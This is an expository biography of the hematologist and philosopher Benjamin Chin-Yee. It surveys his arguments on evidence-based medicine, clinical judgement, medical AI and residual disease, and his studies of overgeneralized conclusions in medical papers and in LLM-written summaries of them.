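# Benjamin Chin-Yee, hematologist and philosopher of medicine

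## Training, hospital work and university posts

Benjamin Chin-Yee is a Canadian philosopher of medicine and a hematologist, a doctor who treats diseases of the blood. He heads laboratory hematology at London Health Sciences Centre, a teaching hospital in London, Ontario, and is an assistant professor at Western University in the same city. His philosophical writing is mostly about how doctors should reason from research to the care of individual patients, and how artificial intelligence changes that reasoning.

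Readers outside medicine may know the name from a 2025 study of chatbots that overstate science. Chin-Yee wrote it with the philosopher Uwe Peters, under the title *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. A doctor with no time for a twelve-page report of a drug trial can paste it into one and ask for a paragraph. Peters and Chin-Yee found that such summaries often claim more than the original. (Ian Chin-Yee, who also practises hematology at Western, is a different author.)

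### Medicine and philosophy, 2012 to 2022

Chin-Yee earned a science degree in biology from McGill University in Montreal in 2013. He spent his final year as a visiting student at Fitzwilliam College, Cambridge, taking classes in the history and philosophy of science. In an interview for Gates Cambridge's *Taking a critical approach to precision oncology* (2022), he called the year "an a-ha moment" because the discipline addressed questions that had interested him for a while but that he had not yet articulated.

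He then entered medical school at the University of Toronto and studied part-time for a master's degree in history and philosophy of science during his first two years. According to the University of Cambridge, he received the MA in 2015 and the MD in 2017. By the time he qualified, he had published on evidence and the concept of disease in medical and philosophical journals.

Chin-Yee then did a residency (hospital training in a specialty) in internal medicine at Toronto from 2017 to 2020. He already wanted to do a PhD in philosophy, but he told Gates Cambridge that he preferred to finish his general and specialist training first so that he could put the philosophical questions in a clinical context. The first wave of the Covid pandemic came during the last months of his residency.

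He moved to Western for his hematology training, which he was due to finish in June 2022, according to Western News, the university's news service. During those years he was also a postdoctoral member of Western's Rotman Institute of Philosophy, where philosophers work on questions from the sciences. He held that position as a medical doctor, before starting a PhD. He also joined Western's Clinician Investigator Program, which gives doctors in specialist training protected time for research.

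AMS Healthcare, a Canadian charity, awarded Chin-Yee its 2020 fellowship in compassion and artificial intelligence. His project used a large cancer database to look for disparities that might arise when doctors predict patients' outcomes from genetic data and machine learning, according to AMS Healthcare's *Exploring the impact of genomics and AI on health equity*. Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Benjamin Chin-Yee*, a profile from the same period, names him and Anargyros Xenocostas as the leaders of a laboratory study of myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow diseases. They set out to profile patients' genes, the chemical marks that regulate those genes, and the proteins in their cells to find what makes the disease progress.

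In 2018, he also began lecturing to Toronto medical residents on research methods from the humanities and social sciences. He began lecturing to McMaster University's medical students on epistemology (the theory of knowledge) in 2019, and to Western's residents on ethics and medical technology in 2021.

### The Cambridge doctorate

In 2022 Chin-Yee won a Gates Cambridge scholarship, which pays the full cost of study at Cambridge. Western News reported 79 new scholars that year, three of them Canadian. He joined King's College that autumn to write a thesis in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science. His supervisor was the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, best known for *Medical Nihilism* (2018), which argues for low confidence in the effectiveness of medical treatments.

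The subject was precision oncology, which tries to fit cancer treatment to the patient using biomarkers and targeted drugs. A biomarker is a measurable sign, often a mutation in the tumor's genes. Chronic myeloid leukemia is the standard example of success. Nearly all patients carry the same fused gene, a test detects it, and the drug imatinib blocks the protein the gene produces. Few cancers can be detected and treated this simply. Chin-Yee wanted to know what the term "precision" implies in the harder cases and what doctors should tell patients about it. "It's easy to be seduced by shiny new advances in cancer medicine," he told Gates Cambridge before he started, though he also said that targeted therapies excited him.

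Chin-Yee planned to follow precision oncology from basic science through clinical research to patient care, according to his statement in Gates Cambridge's *Benjamin Chin-Yee*. With the philosopher Anya Plutynski, he wrote about when a mutation counts as "actionable", meaning that finding it should change what a doctor does. On his own, he wrote about minimal residual disease, the small number of cancer cells that sensitive tests can still find after treatment. A handbook chapter, Chin-Yee (2024), connects such conceptual questions to older ones in philosophy about how to define and classify diseases and what it means to say that something causes them. The chapter lists him at both Cambridge and Western's hematology division, so he kept his tie to the Canadian hospital during the doctorate.

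Chin-Yee has completed his PhD, most likely in 2025. His Western University faculty page, *Benjamin Chin-Yee*, and an entry of the same title in the university's directory of experts both list the degree. Stegenga's curriculum vitae, *Jacob Stegenga*, includes him among former doctoral students with the year 2025, and Gates Cambridge now lists him as an alumnus.

Some university pages still describe his PhD as unfinished. A later profile from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy says he is "currently completing" the degree, but it also lists the 2025 study of LLMs as forthcoming, so the text is older than the study. His Cambridge page, which calls him a PhD student, is also out of date. A more serious discrepancy is that he is missing from the Cambridge department's list of people who took the PhD in 2025. However, that list relies partly on corrections from alumni, and it also omits two people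 whom Stegenga counts as finishing in 2024. For two others it gives a later year than Stegenga does, which is a reason to treat 2025 as approximate. None of these listings gives the title of Chin-Yee's thesis.

### The post at Western

Western University's *Welcome Dr. Ben Chin-Yee* announced his appointment as a hematologist and assistant professor from January 1, 2025, and credited him with more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. His main appointment is in the Department of Pathology and Laboratory Medicine, and the Rotman Institute also lists him in the departments of Medicine and Philosophy. The welcome notice named him head of the hematology division, and his faculty page now gives his title as Division Head of Laboratory Hematology.

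Chin-Yee is both a clinical hematologist, who sees patients, and a laboratory hematologist, who is responsible for the blood and bone marrow tests that other doctors order. In the laboratory, machines do most of the counting, and technologists pick out the samples that look abnormal. The hematologist examines the cells under a microscope, interprets them alongside the other results, and reports a diagnosis or asks for another test. Chin-Yee focuses on myeloid neoplasms, paroxysmal nocturnal hemoglobinuria and other rare blood disorders.

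Myeloid neoplasms are abnormal growths of the bone marrow cells that produce red cells, platelets and several kinds of white cell. One mutated cell multiplies, and its descendants crowd out or outnumber the healthy ones. In myeloproliferative neoplasms, the marrow makes too many cells. A patient with polycythemia vera, for instance, has too many red cells, which thicken the blood and make it clot more easily. In myelodysplastic neoplasms, which Chin-Yee studied with Xenocostas, the marrow makes defective cells, many of which die before they reach the bloodstream. The patient becomes anemic, bleeds or catches infections, and in some cases the disease turns into acute leukemia.

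Flow cytometry, one of the main tools for distinguishing such diseases, examines cells one at a time. A technologist mixes the sample with antibodies that each stick to a particular protein and carry a fluorescent dye. The instrument then draws the cells in single file past a laser. How a cell scatters the light indicates its size and how grainy it is inside, and the colors it gives off show which proteins it carries. The readings from many thousands of cells form clusters on a graph. The hematologist looks for a cluster that should not be there, or for a familiar one whose cells lack a protein they should have.

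Paroxysmal nocturnal hemoglobinuria begins when a blood stem cell acquires a mutation that stops it from making a molecular anchor for certain surface proteins. Its descendants lack these proteins, two of which normally protect red cells from complement, a set of immune proteins that punctures invading microbes. Complement therefore destroys the patient's red cells. Their red pigment, hemoglobin, escapes into the urine and darkens it, typically in the morning, which gave the disease its name. The patient may also develop dangerous blood clots. Flow cytometry confirms the diagnosis by counting the cells that lack the anchored proteins, and drugs that block complement can treat the disease.

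Chin-Yee received the Young Investigator Award at the 2026 Toronto Complement Conference. Western University's announcement, *Congratulations to Dr. Ben Chin-Yee* (2026), also reported an AMS Healthcare grant, shared with Cyrus Hsia, Matthew Cecchini and Luojun Wang, for a project on using AI to help patients understand a blood cancer diagnosis.

His faculty page also lists an interest in "laboratory utilization", meaning how often doctors order tests and whether the tests do any good. The page links this interest to Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies publish lists of tests and treatments that doctors should question. The campaign often targets daily blood counts for stable hospital patients.

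One reason not to order laboratory tests freely is that more tests produce more false alarms. Laboratories usually set a test's normal range to include 95 percent of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty gets an "abnormal" result. If a doctor orders twenty unrelated tests for a healthy person, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. (Many real tests overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat.) Each false alarm can lead to further tests, some of them invasive. Laboratories can reduce the number of false alarms by taking a test off a standard order form, setting a minimum interval before anyone repeats it, or showing doctors how their ordering compares with their colleagues'. Omitting a test can also harm a patient, so a laboratory that cuts orders has to check that doctors are not missing diagnoses.

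### Collaborators and terms

Chin-Yee's longest philosophical collaboration is with Ross Upshur, a family physician and professor at the University of Toronto who writes on evidence and ethics in medicine. Their first joint article appeared in 2015, while Chin-Yee was a medical student, and Upshur was later on the team for the AMS fellowship project. Chin-Yee has also written with Jonathan Fuller, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh who also trained as a doctor. They wrote on clinical judgement in 2018 and, with Upshur, on medical evidence in 2024.

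Much of Chin-Yee's work with Upshur and Fuller concerns evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on systematically appraised research, with randomized trials usually ranked above clinical experience. A randomized trial assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison by chance, so that the two groups differ systematically only in what they receive. Supporters of the movement often cite a case from the 1980s, when doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often came before sudden death. A randomized trial then found that patients on the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

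Clinical judgement is the reasoning a clinician uses to decide what to do for a particular patient. Suppose trials show that a blood thinner prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. One patient with the condition is 88, falls often, and bleeds easily because a myelodysplastic neoplasm keeps her platelets low. Trials tend to exclude people like her. The trials' average result still matters, but her doctor has to weigh it against the risk of bleeding and what she most wants to avoid.

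Uwe Peters, the co-author of the LLM study, is a philosopher at Utrecht University who works on bias and generalization in science. He and Chin-Yee share an interest in generics, which are general statements with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". That sentence does not specify how many patients benefit, which ones, or by how much. People accept generics even when they have many exceptions. For example, "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" sounds true, although most mosquitoes do not carry it. A more exact report of a statin trial might read "in this trial, adults aged 50 to 75 who took the drug had fewer heart attacks over five years than those who did not". A doctor with an 85-year-old patient can see from the longer sentence, but not from the generic, that the trial did not include anyone of that age.

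## Philosophical arguments about clinical judgement, evidence and AI

Chin-Yee (2014) was still a medical student when he criticised evidence-based medicine in *Underdetermination in evidence-based medicine*. He based his criticism on the problem that evidence can "underdetermine" a theory, meaning that it fits more than one conclusion and logic alone cannot settle which is right. For example, a disappointing drug trial can mean that the drug does not work, or that the researchers chose the wrong dose or enrolled the wrong patients.

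The idea comes from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. Suppose a theory about how a drug works, combined with a trial's background assumptions, such as that patients took their pills, predicts longer survival. If patients do not live longer, then the theory, the assumptions or both are false, and the researchers still have to decide which.

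Chin-Yee's main example is gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that blocks a growth-promoting protein called EGFR. In ISEL, a large randomized trial, patients on gefitinib did not live significantly longer than the control group. The investigators suggested that the dose might have been too low, that smoke exposure at some sites might have mattered, or that the patients' cancers were too resistant to respond to any drug. Others concluded that gefitinib was ineffective. Chin-Yee's explanation is that the drug worked in some patients, those with EGFR mutations, and that the trial tested the wrong population. If, hypothetically, one patient in ten gained ten months and the other nine gained nothing, the average gain would be one month, which a trial could easily fail to distinguish from chance.

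His argument against ranking trials above everything else runs roughly as follows:

1. A trial tests a belief about a disease or drug only together with assumptions about dose, adherence, patients' other illnesses and so on.
2. Trials carry more such assumptions than laboratory experiments do, because researchers have less control over patients than over cells.
3. A failed trial therefore gives little reason to revise any one belief about how the disease or the drug works.
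4. Evidence-based medicine nonetheless ranks trials above laboratory research.
5. So doctors and funders who follow the ranking will neglect the knowledge of mechanisms that leads to new treatments.

The claim that trials require more assumptions is the weakest step in the argument. A doctor who reasons from a mouse or a cell line to a patient has to make the large assumption that the two are alike in the ways that matter. A trial usually involves less guesswork about whether a drug helps people. Later randomized trials in patients with EGFR mutations also helped establish how to use gefitinib, although researchers needed the biology to know whom to enroll.

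Another of Chin-Yee's examples partly weakens his case. An early trial suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, and animal researchers then found a plausible mechanism for the difference. A larger trial found no difference. Leaders of evidence-based medicine cite this as a warning that people can invent a biological explanation for almost anything. Chin-Yee replies that the biology could still matter for dosing, as it does with the sleeping pill zolpidem, which men and women process differently. He may be right, but doctors who had trusted the mechanism would have withheld a useful drug from women.

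Imatinib, a leukemia drug, supports his argument better. Researchers identified the abnormal chromosome behind the disease in 1960 and found a drug against its protein in 1996. Nearly all patients in an early trial without a control group went into remission. Doctors already had strong grounds for confidence in the drug before the randomized comparison came in 2003. When some leukemias became resistant, knowledge of the mechanism guided the search for new drugs. Chin-Yee also thinks basic science gives good reason to doubt the randomized trials that have favored homeopathy.

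He wants doctors to use both kinds of evidence, and the examples support that. He does not want to move the laboratory to the top.

### Statistics and the patient's story

In *Clinical judgement in the era of big data and predictive analytics* (2018), Chin-Yee and Upshur contrasted two ways doctors can reason and argued for combining them. In data-driven, mathematical reasoning, the doctor turns findings into a probability. Narrative, virtue-based reasoning starts from the patient's own account of the illness and relies on practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for.

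Chin-Yee and Upshur's briefing for AMS Healthcare, *L’impact de l’intelligence artificielle sur le jugement clinique* (2020), illustrates the contrast with examples. One is the Wells score, which adds up points to estimate the risk of a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors add points if they think a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, so the score depends partly on their own impression. Another is a deep learning program from Stanford that uses hospital records to predict which patients will die within three to twelve months. The Stanford team used it to recommend palliative care, but someone still has to decide when to raise the subject with the patient, whether to give numbers, and how to explain what to expect.

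The argument is that doctors need something besides statistics, because good care takes both estimates and interpretation, and statistical methods supply only the estimates. Few supporters of evidence-based medicine would deny this conclusion. Chin-Yee and Upshur themselves quote David Sackett, a pioneer of the movement, who wrote in 1996 that research can inform a clinician's expertise but never replace it. It is harder to say what a doctor should do when the score and their own impression disagree. Chin-Yee and Upshur appeal to practical wisdom, which is difficult to test because people tend to credit a doctor with it after the decision has turned out well.

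### Three problems with medical AI

A year later, in *Three Problems with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Chin-Yee and Upshur (2019) examined the assumptions made by enthusiasts for the technology.

Their "epistemological-ontological" problem is that data depend on prior theory. Someone decides what to measure and how to classify it, and an algorithm trained on the resulting data reflects those decisions. In *A Little Bit of Cancer?*, Chin-Yee (2026) points out that experts published competing classifications of blood cancers, including acute myeloid leukemia, in 2022. A program that learns to recognize leukemia from samples experts labeled under one system will apply that system's definition, however many samples it sees. This refutes the idea that big data can provide knowledge without theory. It does not show that doctors do better, since they learn from the same classifications.

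The "epistemological-logical" problem concerns the limits of algorithms, especially their reliability and interpretability. The AMS briefing gives examples of both. A small change in the angle of an image can lead a neural network to a badly wrong answer, while an experienced radiologist would notice the rotation. A program that predicts deaths well in one hospital's past records may do worse in another hospital, or on the same hospital's next patients. Unrepresentative samples are one cause, and Chin-Yee later co-wrote a review of AI and health equity. Deep networks are hard to interpret because they combine so many weak patterns that a doctor often cannot find out why one gave a particular answer.

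Defenders of AI reply that a doctor's intuition is also a black box. Chin-Yee and Upshur answer that doctors are responsible for their decisions and owe patients an explanation. That is a good reason to keep a person accountable, but a weaker reason to require every tool to be transparent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they could justify prescribing it by its results.

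Chin-Yee and Upshur argue that numbers cannot capture human experience, which they call the "phenomenological" problem. A doctor cannot learn from a pain score of seven whether the patient can sleep or is frightened of what the pain means. The point was easier to make in 2019, when medical AI mostly meant software for images and tables of data. A patient can now describe her fear in her own words to an LLM as well as to a doctor, and neither has direct access to her experience. The argument therefore separates the doctor from the machine only if it includes an account of what a human listener adds.

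Chin-Yee and Upshur use the physicist Ursula Franklin's term "reciprocity" for an exchange in which each side can change the other's assumptions. In some laboratories, a neural network sorts white blood cells, but a person checks the surprising results. A radiologist puzzled by a scan calls the treating doctor, learns more about the patient, and may read the scan differently.

From this they conclude that AI will probably "support, but not replace" physicians' judgement, in the words of AMS Healthcare's *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical judgment*. They allow that it could free doctors' time for patients, but warn that electronic records were also supposed to improve efficiency and added to burnout. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that only people can do the interpreting, which the three problems do not establish. They relied partly on the limits of 2020 technology,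 which could not hold a conversation about a patient's goals. LLMs can, which dates that part of the case but not the part about responsibility.

### Evidence as an argument

If neither a trial nor an algorithm can settle a decision alone, doctors need a way to combine different kinds of evidence. Fuller, Chin-Yee and Upshur (2024), in *The argument framework is a flexible approach to evidence in healthcare*, propose treating evidence as support for the steps of an argument. They draw on the sciences of reasoning and offer the framework as an alternative to medicine's "measurement framework". Fuller (2025) lists the four-page proposal among his commentaries, not his peer-reviewed articles.

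Reviewers of medical evidence commonly grade each study by its design, pool the results, and rate their confidence in the average effect. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Blunt objected that such hierarchies rest on the mistaken assumption that one can judge each study's impact in isolation. Someone who thinks in terms of arguments starts with the conclusion, asks what would have to be true for it to hold, and looks for evidence on each point.

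Take the 88-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, frequent falls and low platelets. The conclusion to examine is that she should take a blood thinner. A doctor could lay out the argument like this:

| What has to be true | Where to look | How well it holds for her |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation | Randomized trials | Very well |
| They would do so in her | Trial entry criteria, knowledge of how clots form | Plausible, though trials tend to exclude such patients |
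| Her risk of stroke is high enough to matter | Studies that follow untreated patients | Well, given her age |
| The added bleeding would not outweigh the benefit | Her platelet count, her falls, records of similar patients | Doubtful |
| She would accept that trade | A conversation with her | Unknown until someone asks |

Suppose the drug would cut her yearly risk of stroke from 6 percent to 2 percent and raise her risk of serious bleeding by 2 percentage points. Many patients would take it. If her low platelets push the added bleeding risk to 8 points, the drug is not worth taking unless she fears a stroke far more than a bleed. The trials are equally good in both situations, and "Blood thinners prevent strokes", a generic statement of the kind Chin-Yee has studied in reports of clinical trials, is equally true.

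Laying out the steps shows the doctor that another large trial in healthier people would help this patient very little, while data on bleeding with low platelets would help a lot. This differs from current practice less than it may seem, because raters using GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence, already lower the rating when trial participants differ from the patients in question. A fixed ranking is also hard to manipulate, whereas a doctor who wants to prescribe the drug can build an argument from convenient premises. The approach therefore works best when a colleague checks the steps.

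### What a few remaining cancer cells can justify

In his own specialty, Chin-Yee used this kind of reconstruction on tests for minimal, or measurable, residual disease after cancer treatment. Flow cytometry can find one leukemic cell among more than ten thousand, and molecular methods can find one in a million. Oncologists increasingly use the result to decide on further treatment. In 2024 Chin-Yee set out the reasoning they would need:

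1. Residual disease means that the probability of relapse is above some threshold: P(R) > θ.
2. When the probability of relapse is above θ, treatment T is appropriate.
3. So residual disease is a reason to give T.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion holds for any cancer for which its premises are true. They are true for acute lymphoblastic leukemia. Patients with residual cells face a high risk of relapse, and stronger chemotherapy, targeted drugs or a stem cell transplant can prevent it. A negative result is also useful because it lets doctors spare patients those treatments, but it does not prove that the cancer has gone. If the marrow holds a trillion cells, a test that detects one in a million could miss nearly a million cancer cells.

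Cancer cells that remain after treatment cause relapse only if they can regrow the cancer by themselves and have a strong enough advantage over normal cells to do so. Chin-Yee doubts that this always holds in multiple myeloma and chronic lymphocytic leukemia, which often progress slowly. More than 5 percent of people over seventy carry a precursor of myeloma, and only about 1 percent of them progress to myeloma each year. At that rate, about 90 percent would still not have myeloma after ten years. The few cells left after myeloma treatment might sometimes behave more like the precursor than like the original cancer.

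The treatment premise is also less secure in these diseases. In a simple model, early treatment brings a benefit B to patients who would otherwise relapse and a harm H to everyone who gets it. Treatment is worthwhile when P(R) × B > H, so the threshold θ is H/B. Patients with myeloma are often older and tolerate intensive treatment badly, which raises H. Many respond well if doctors wait until relapse to treat them, which lowers B. Both raise the threshold, so a risk of relapse that justifies treatment in a child with acute leukemia may not justify it in a 75-year-old with myeloma.

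A positive test can therefore justify predicting a relapse without justifying treatment. According to Western University, Chin-Yee wrote again about the limits of what the test can tell doctors in *The Lancet Haematology* in 2025, with Laplane and Sujobert. ecancer's *Measurable residual disease shows strong potential as an early indicator of survival* (2025) describes a HARMONY Alliance study in which the test appeared to give an early and reliable indication of long-term outcomes in acute myeloid leukemia. This supports the relapse premise for that disease, but to support the treatment premise, researchers would have to show that patients do better when doctors act on the result.

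BioWorld reported that the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in January 2026 on using residual disease to support faster approval of myeloma drugs, after its advisers had voted 12–0 in favor. A measure that helps compare two groups in a trial can still be a poor guide to one patient's care. European opinion remained more skeptical about using residual disease for either drug approval or patient care, according to AJMC's *Measurable Residual Disease in Decision-Making* (2025).

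Tests that find tiny amounts of disease also raise the question of what to call it. Some oncologists want to rename slow-growing early cancers so that patients don't rush into treatment they don't need. Chin-Yee would keep the word "cancer" and change what people think it obliges them to do. The philosopher Stephen John had argued that a diagnosis resembles a judge's verdict because it turns a person into a patient as well as describing the body. Chin-Yee compares a fungal nail infection with a slow-growing lymphoma. In his example, both spread slowly, carry a small risk of serious harm, and have a six-month treatment that cures 60 percent of patients. People shrug off the infection, but with the lymphoma they join a support group and come to think of themselves as survivors. He wants to weaken the expectation that a cancer patient must fight, so that living with a small cancer becomes an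 ordinary choice. His proposal avoids euphemism, but changing what a whole society associates with the word "cancer" would take far longer than renaming a disease.

### When the machine predicts better

The long record of formulas that match or beat clinicians is a challenge to Chin-Yee's defense of clinical judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* that reasoning with a mathematical model is better than reasoning without one, and Chin-Yee and Upshur acknowledge that cognitive psychology supports him. If Meehl is right, a doctor who adjusts a good prediction by instinct will usually make it worse. Meehl allowed for exceptions, such as overriding a formula's prediction that a man will go to the movies tonight if he has just broken his leg. But people see exceptions far more often than they occur, so combining a formula with clinical judgement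 is a poor approach to pure forecasting unless the doctor knows something the formula leaves out.

Studies from 2026 show why a good forecast may not be enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use an LLM or any source they liked. The LLMs alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent of cases, compared with 56.3 percent for the LLMs alone.

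That is good evidence for Chin-Yee and Upshur's emphasis on the exchange between patient and adviser, but it doesn't show that the adviser has to be human, since no group in the experiment consulted doctors. The experiment also used old models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), and developers can train newer ones to ask better questions.

Rao and colleagues tested 21 LLMs on 29 written cases, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis. On the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider early on, every model failed more than 80 percent of the time and tended to settle on one answer too soon. An answer failed unless it was completely correct, and the questions required every option that applied. Without doctors' scores on the same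 questions, the failure rate cannot show that doctors do better. Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus were among the best performers, and their developers have since released stronger models.

If a system stayed accurate in new hospitals, with new patients and with people who describe their symptoms badly, that would answer the reliability half of the "epistemological-logical" problem. Interpretability would then matter less for routine results. It would still matter when a result conflicts with the doctor's judgement, because the doctor needs some way to tell which is wrong.

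Data would still depend on theory, because researchers measure accuracy against labels that people chose. A program that found every tiny prostate cancer would get a perfect score, yet it could lead to surgery for thousands of men whose tumors would never have harmed them.

Better prediction would not solve the problem about experience either, because even an exact forecast of strokes and bleeds cannot establish which the 88-year-old should fear more. A better conversation might help her decide, and an LLM may turn out to be good at such conversations. Researchers could test whether patients who talk to one make choices they later stand by. Chin-Yee and Upshur could accept a good result and still hold that she needs a person who understands what the choice means to her, and an accuracy score would not settle that disagreement.

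## Overgeneralization in medical papers and in AI summaries of them

A doctor weighing a trial for a patient like the 88-year-old often knows it only from a sentence or two of its conclusions. Since 2023, Chin-Yee has studied how those sentences can mislead. In *Generalizations in Clinical Trials* (2023), he analyzed common trial conclusions as generics, which leave out quantities, and argued that they run a high risk of misinterpretation, which he calls "slippage". A researcher might write that a drug "improves survival", meaning that patients on it lived longer on average in one trial. A doctor and a patient could both agree that this is true, but the doctor may take it to mean that most patients live longer, and the patient may take it to mean that they certainly will.

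Chin-Yee recommends that researchers avoid generic claims about treatments in public communication, such as trial reports. He would allow them, with vigilance, in private conversations between doctors and patients. The distinction makes sense because a patient can ask the doctor to clarify, an option journal readers usually don't have.

A philosophical article from the following year, *Clinical Reasoning and Generics* (2024), defends generics as suited to clinical reasoning, but also discusses the risk that they distort judgements of frequency or encourage prejudice about groups. This defence is partly compatible with Chin-Yee's stricter advice to people who publish research, because doctors need rules of thumb when treating patients. But doctors learn many of these rules from published research, so a paper's wording can still affect how they treat patients.

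### What 533 medical papers claim

*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) measured how common such claims are in 533 prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. These were all the eligible studies published in *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *JAMA* and *The BMJ* from January 2022 to May 2023.

The reviewers read each article in full and classified its claims about its own results as restricted or generalized. A restricted claim covers only the people in the study, for example by using the past tense or a phrase such as "some European patients". A generalized claim extends the result to patients in general, with or without a hedge such as "may", or recommends a treatment on that basis. The reviewers classified an article as generalized if it contained at least one generalized claim.

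That group contained 285 articles, or 53.5 percent, and only five of them named a country or region in their generalized claims. Generics appeared in 46.2 percent of all articles. The reviewers found no sign that articles with broader claims had larger or more nationally diverse samples. Only 29 of the 285 gave a reason to think the result would hold across nationalities. Researchers in 335 articles acknowledged limits on how far their results applied, but in 175 of those they generalized anyway.

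In *The Lancet*, 83.7 percent of articles made generalized claims, and in *JAMA* 19.1 percent did. *JAMA* instructs authors to avoid "speculation and overgeneralization", while *The Lancet* asks for a "general interpretation" of the results. Peters and colleagues suggest that such instructions may explain part of the gap. Four journals are too few to show this, but an editor could test it by changing a journal's instructions and counting the generalized claims again.

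Nationality is a demanding standard for judging generalizations. It matters for some drugs, such as the clot-preventing drug clopidogrel, which works less well in Pacific Islanders, but it may make little difference for other treatments. The reviewers acknowledge that researchers may have had good reasons for generalizing that they did not write down. The review also did not record whether claims went beyond the age or sex of the people studied, though a doctor with an 88-year-old patient most needs to know the ages of those people. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers word their conclusions than of how many conclusions are wrong.

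The reviewers also examined 143 summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts describe new research for practicing clinicians. Of these, 55.2 percent contained generalized claims, about the same share as in the articles.

### Ten LLMs and 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee then tested whether LLMs preserve the limits of the papers they summarize. According to the contributions statement in the penultimate draft, Peters designed the study, collected and analyzed the data, developed the main arguments and wrote the first draft. Chin-Yee contributed to the concept and design, collected data and revised the manuscript.

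Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 full-length medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from the same four medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Ten LLMs produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and three of them also produced 600 summaries of the articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

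Some models received three prompts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary. The systematic prompt included the advice to take a deep breath and work step by step, which had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

Two researchers then classified each text's conclusion as "generalized" if it contained a generic, a present-tense claim about results, or a recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralization when the summary had at least one of these and the original had none. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 texts and largely agreed with the other two.

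The most common shift was to a generic claim. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients. That sentence omits the doses, the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety that is not in the conclusion Peters and Chin-Yee quote.

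Other shifts were smaller. Researchers wrote that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 changed this to the present tense, "does not significantly increase". Another team wrote that their results supported the Mediterranean diet for patients with cardiovascular disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered", which counted as a shift to a recommendation, although the researchers had nearly recommended it themselves.

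The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. In the original abstracts the number was 20.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
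| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The worst result is LLaMA 3.3 on the accuracy prompt. Of the 80 medical abstracts with restricted conclusions, it broadened 73.

Most of the increase in generalization came from summaries of medical abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from non-medical journals, 88 already had generalized conclusions, which left the LLMs little room to add more. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts included 33 more generalized texts than the originals, and medical abstracts accounted for 30 of the 33. LLaMA 2's summaries of the non-medical abstracts were slightly less generalized than the originals.

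### How large the differences are

Peters and Chin-Yee report their main comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it happens divided by the number where it does not. For the original medical abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 20/80, or 0.25. For LLaMA 3.3 with the simple prompt, they were 89/11, or about 8.1. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 32. The paper's statistical model, which fits all the abstracts, prompts and settings together, gives 39.

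But 89 is only about 4.5 times 20. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of frequencies only when the event is rare, and here it occurred in most of LLaMA's summaries. The paper still describes the result as 39 times "more likely", which many readers will take to mean 39 times as many.

The same problem affects the study's best-known figure. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 600 LLM summaries of full articles with expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half of the expert summaries had generalized conclusions, 83 percent of the LLM summaries would, or 1.7 times as many. If a fifth of the expert summaries did, 55 percent of the LLM summaries would, or 2.7 times as many. Either gap would matter to a doctor, though both are well short of fivefold.

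The figure is also an average across models whose results varied widely. Compared with the experts, the odds were about twice as high in one run of GPT-4 Turbo and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-4o was the only other model in this comparison, so the result does not cover Claude or LLaMA.

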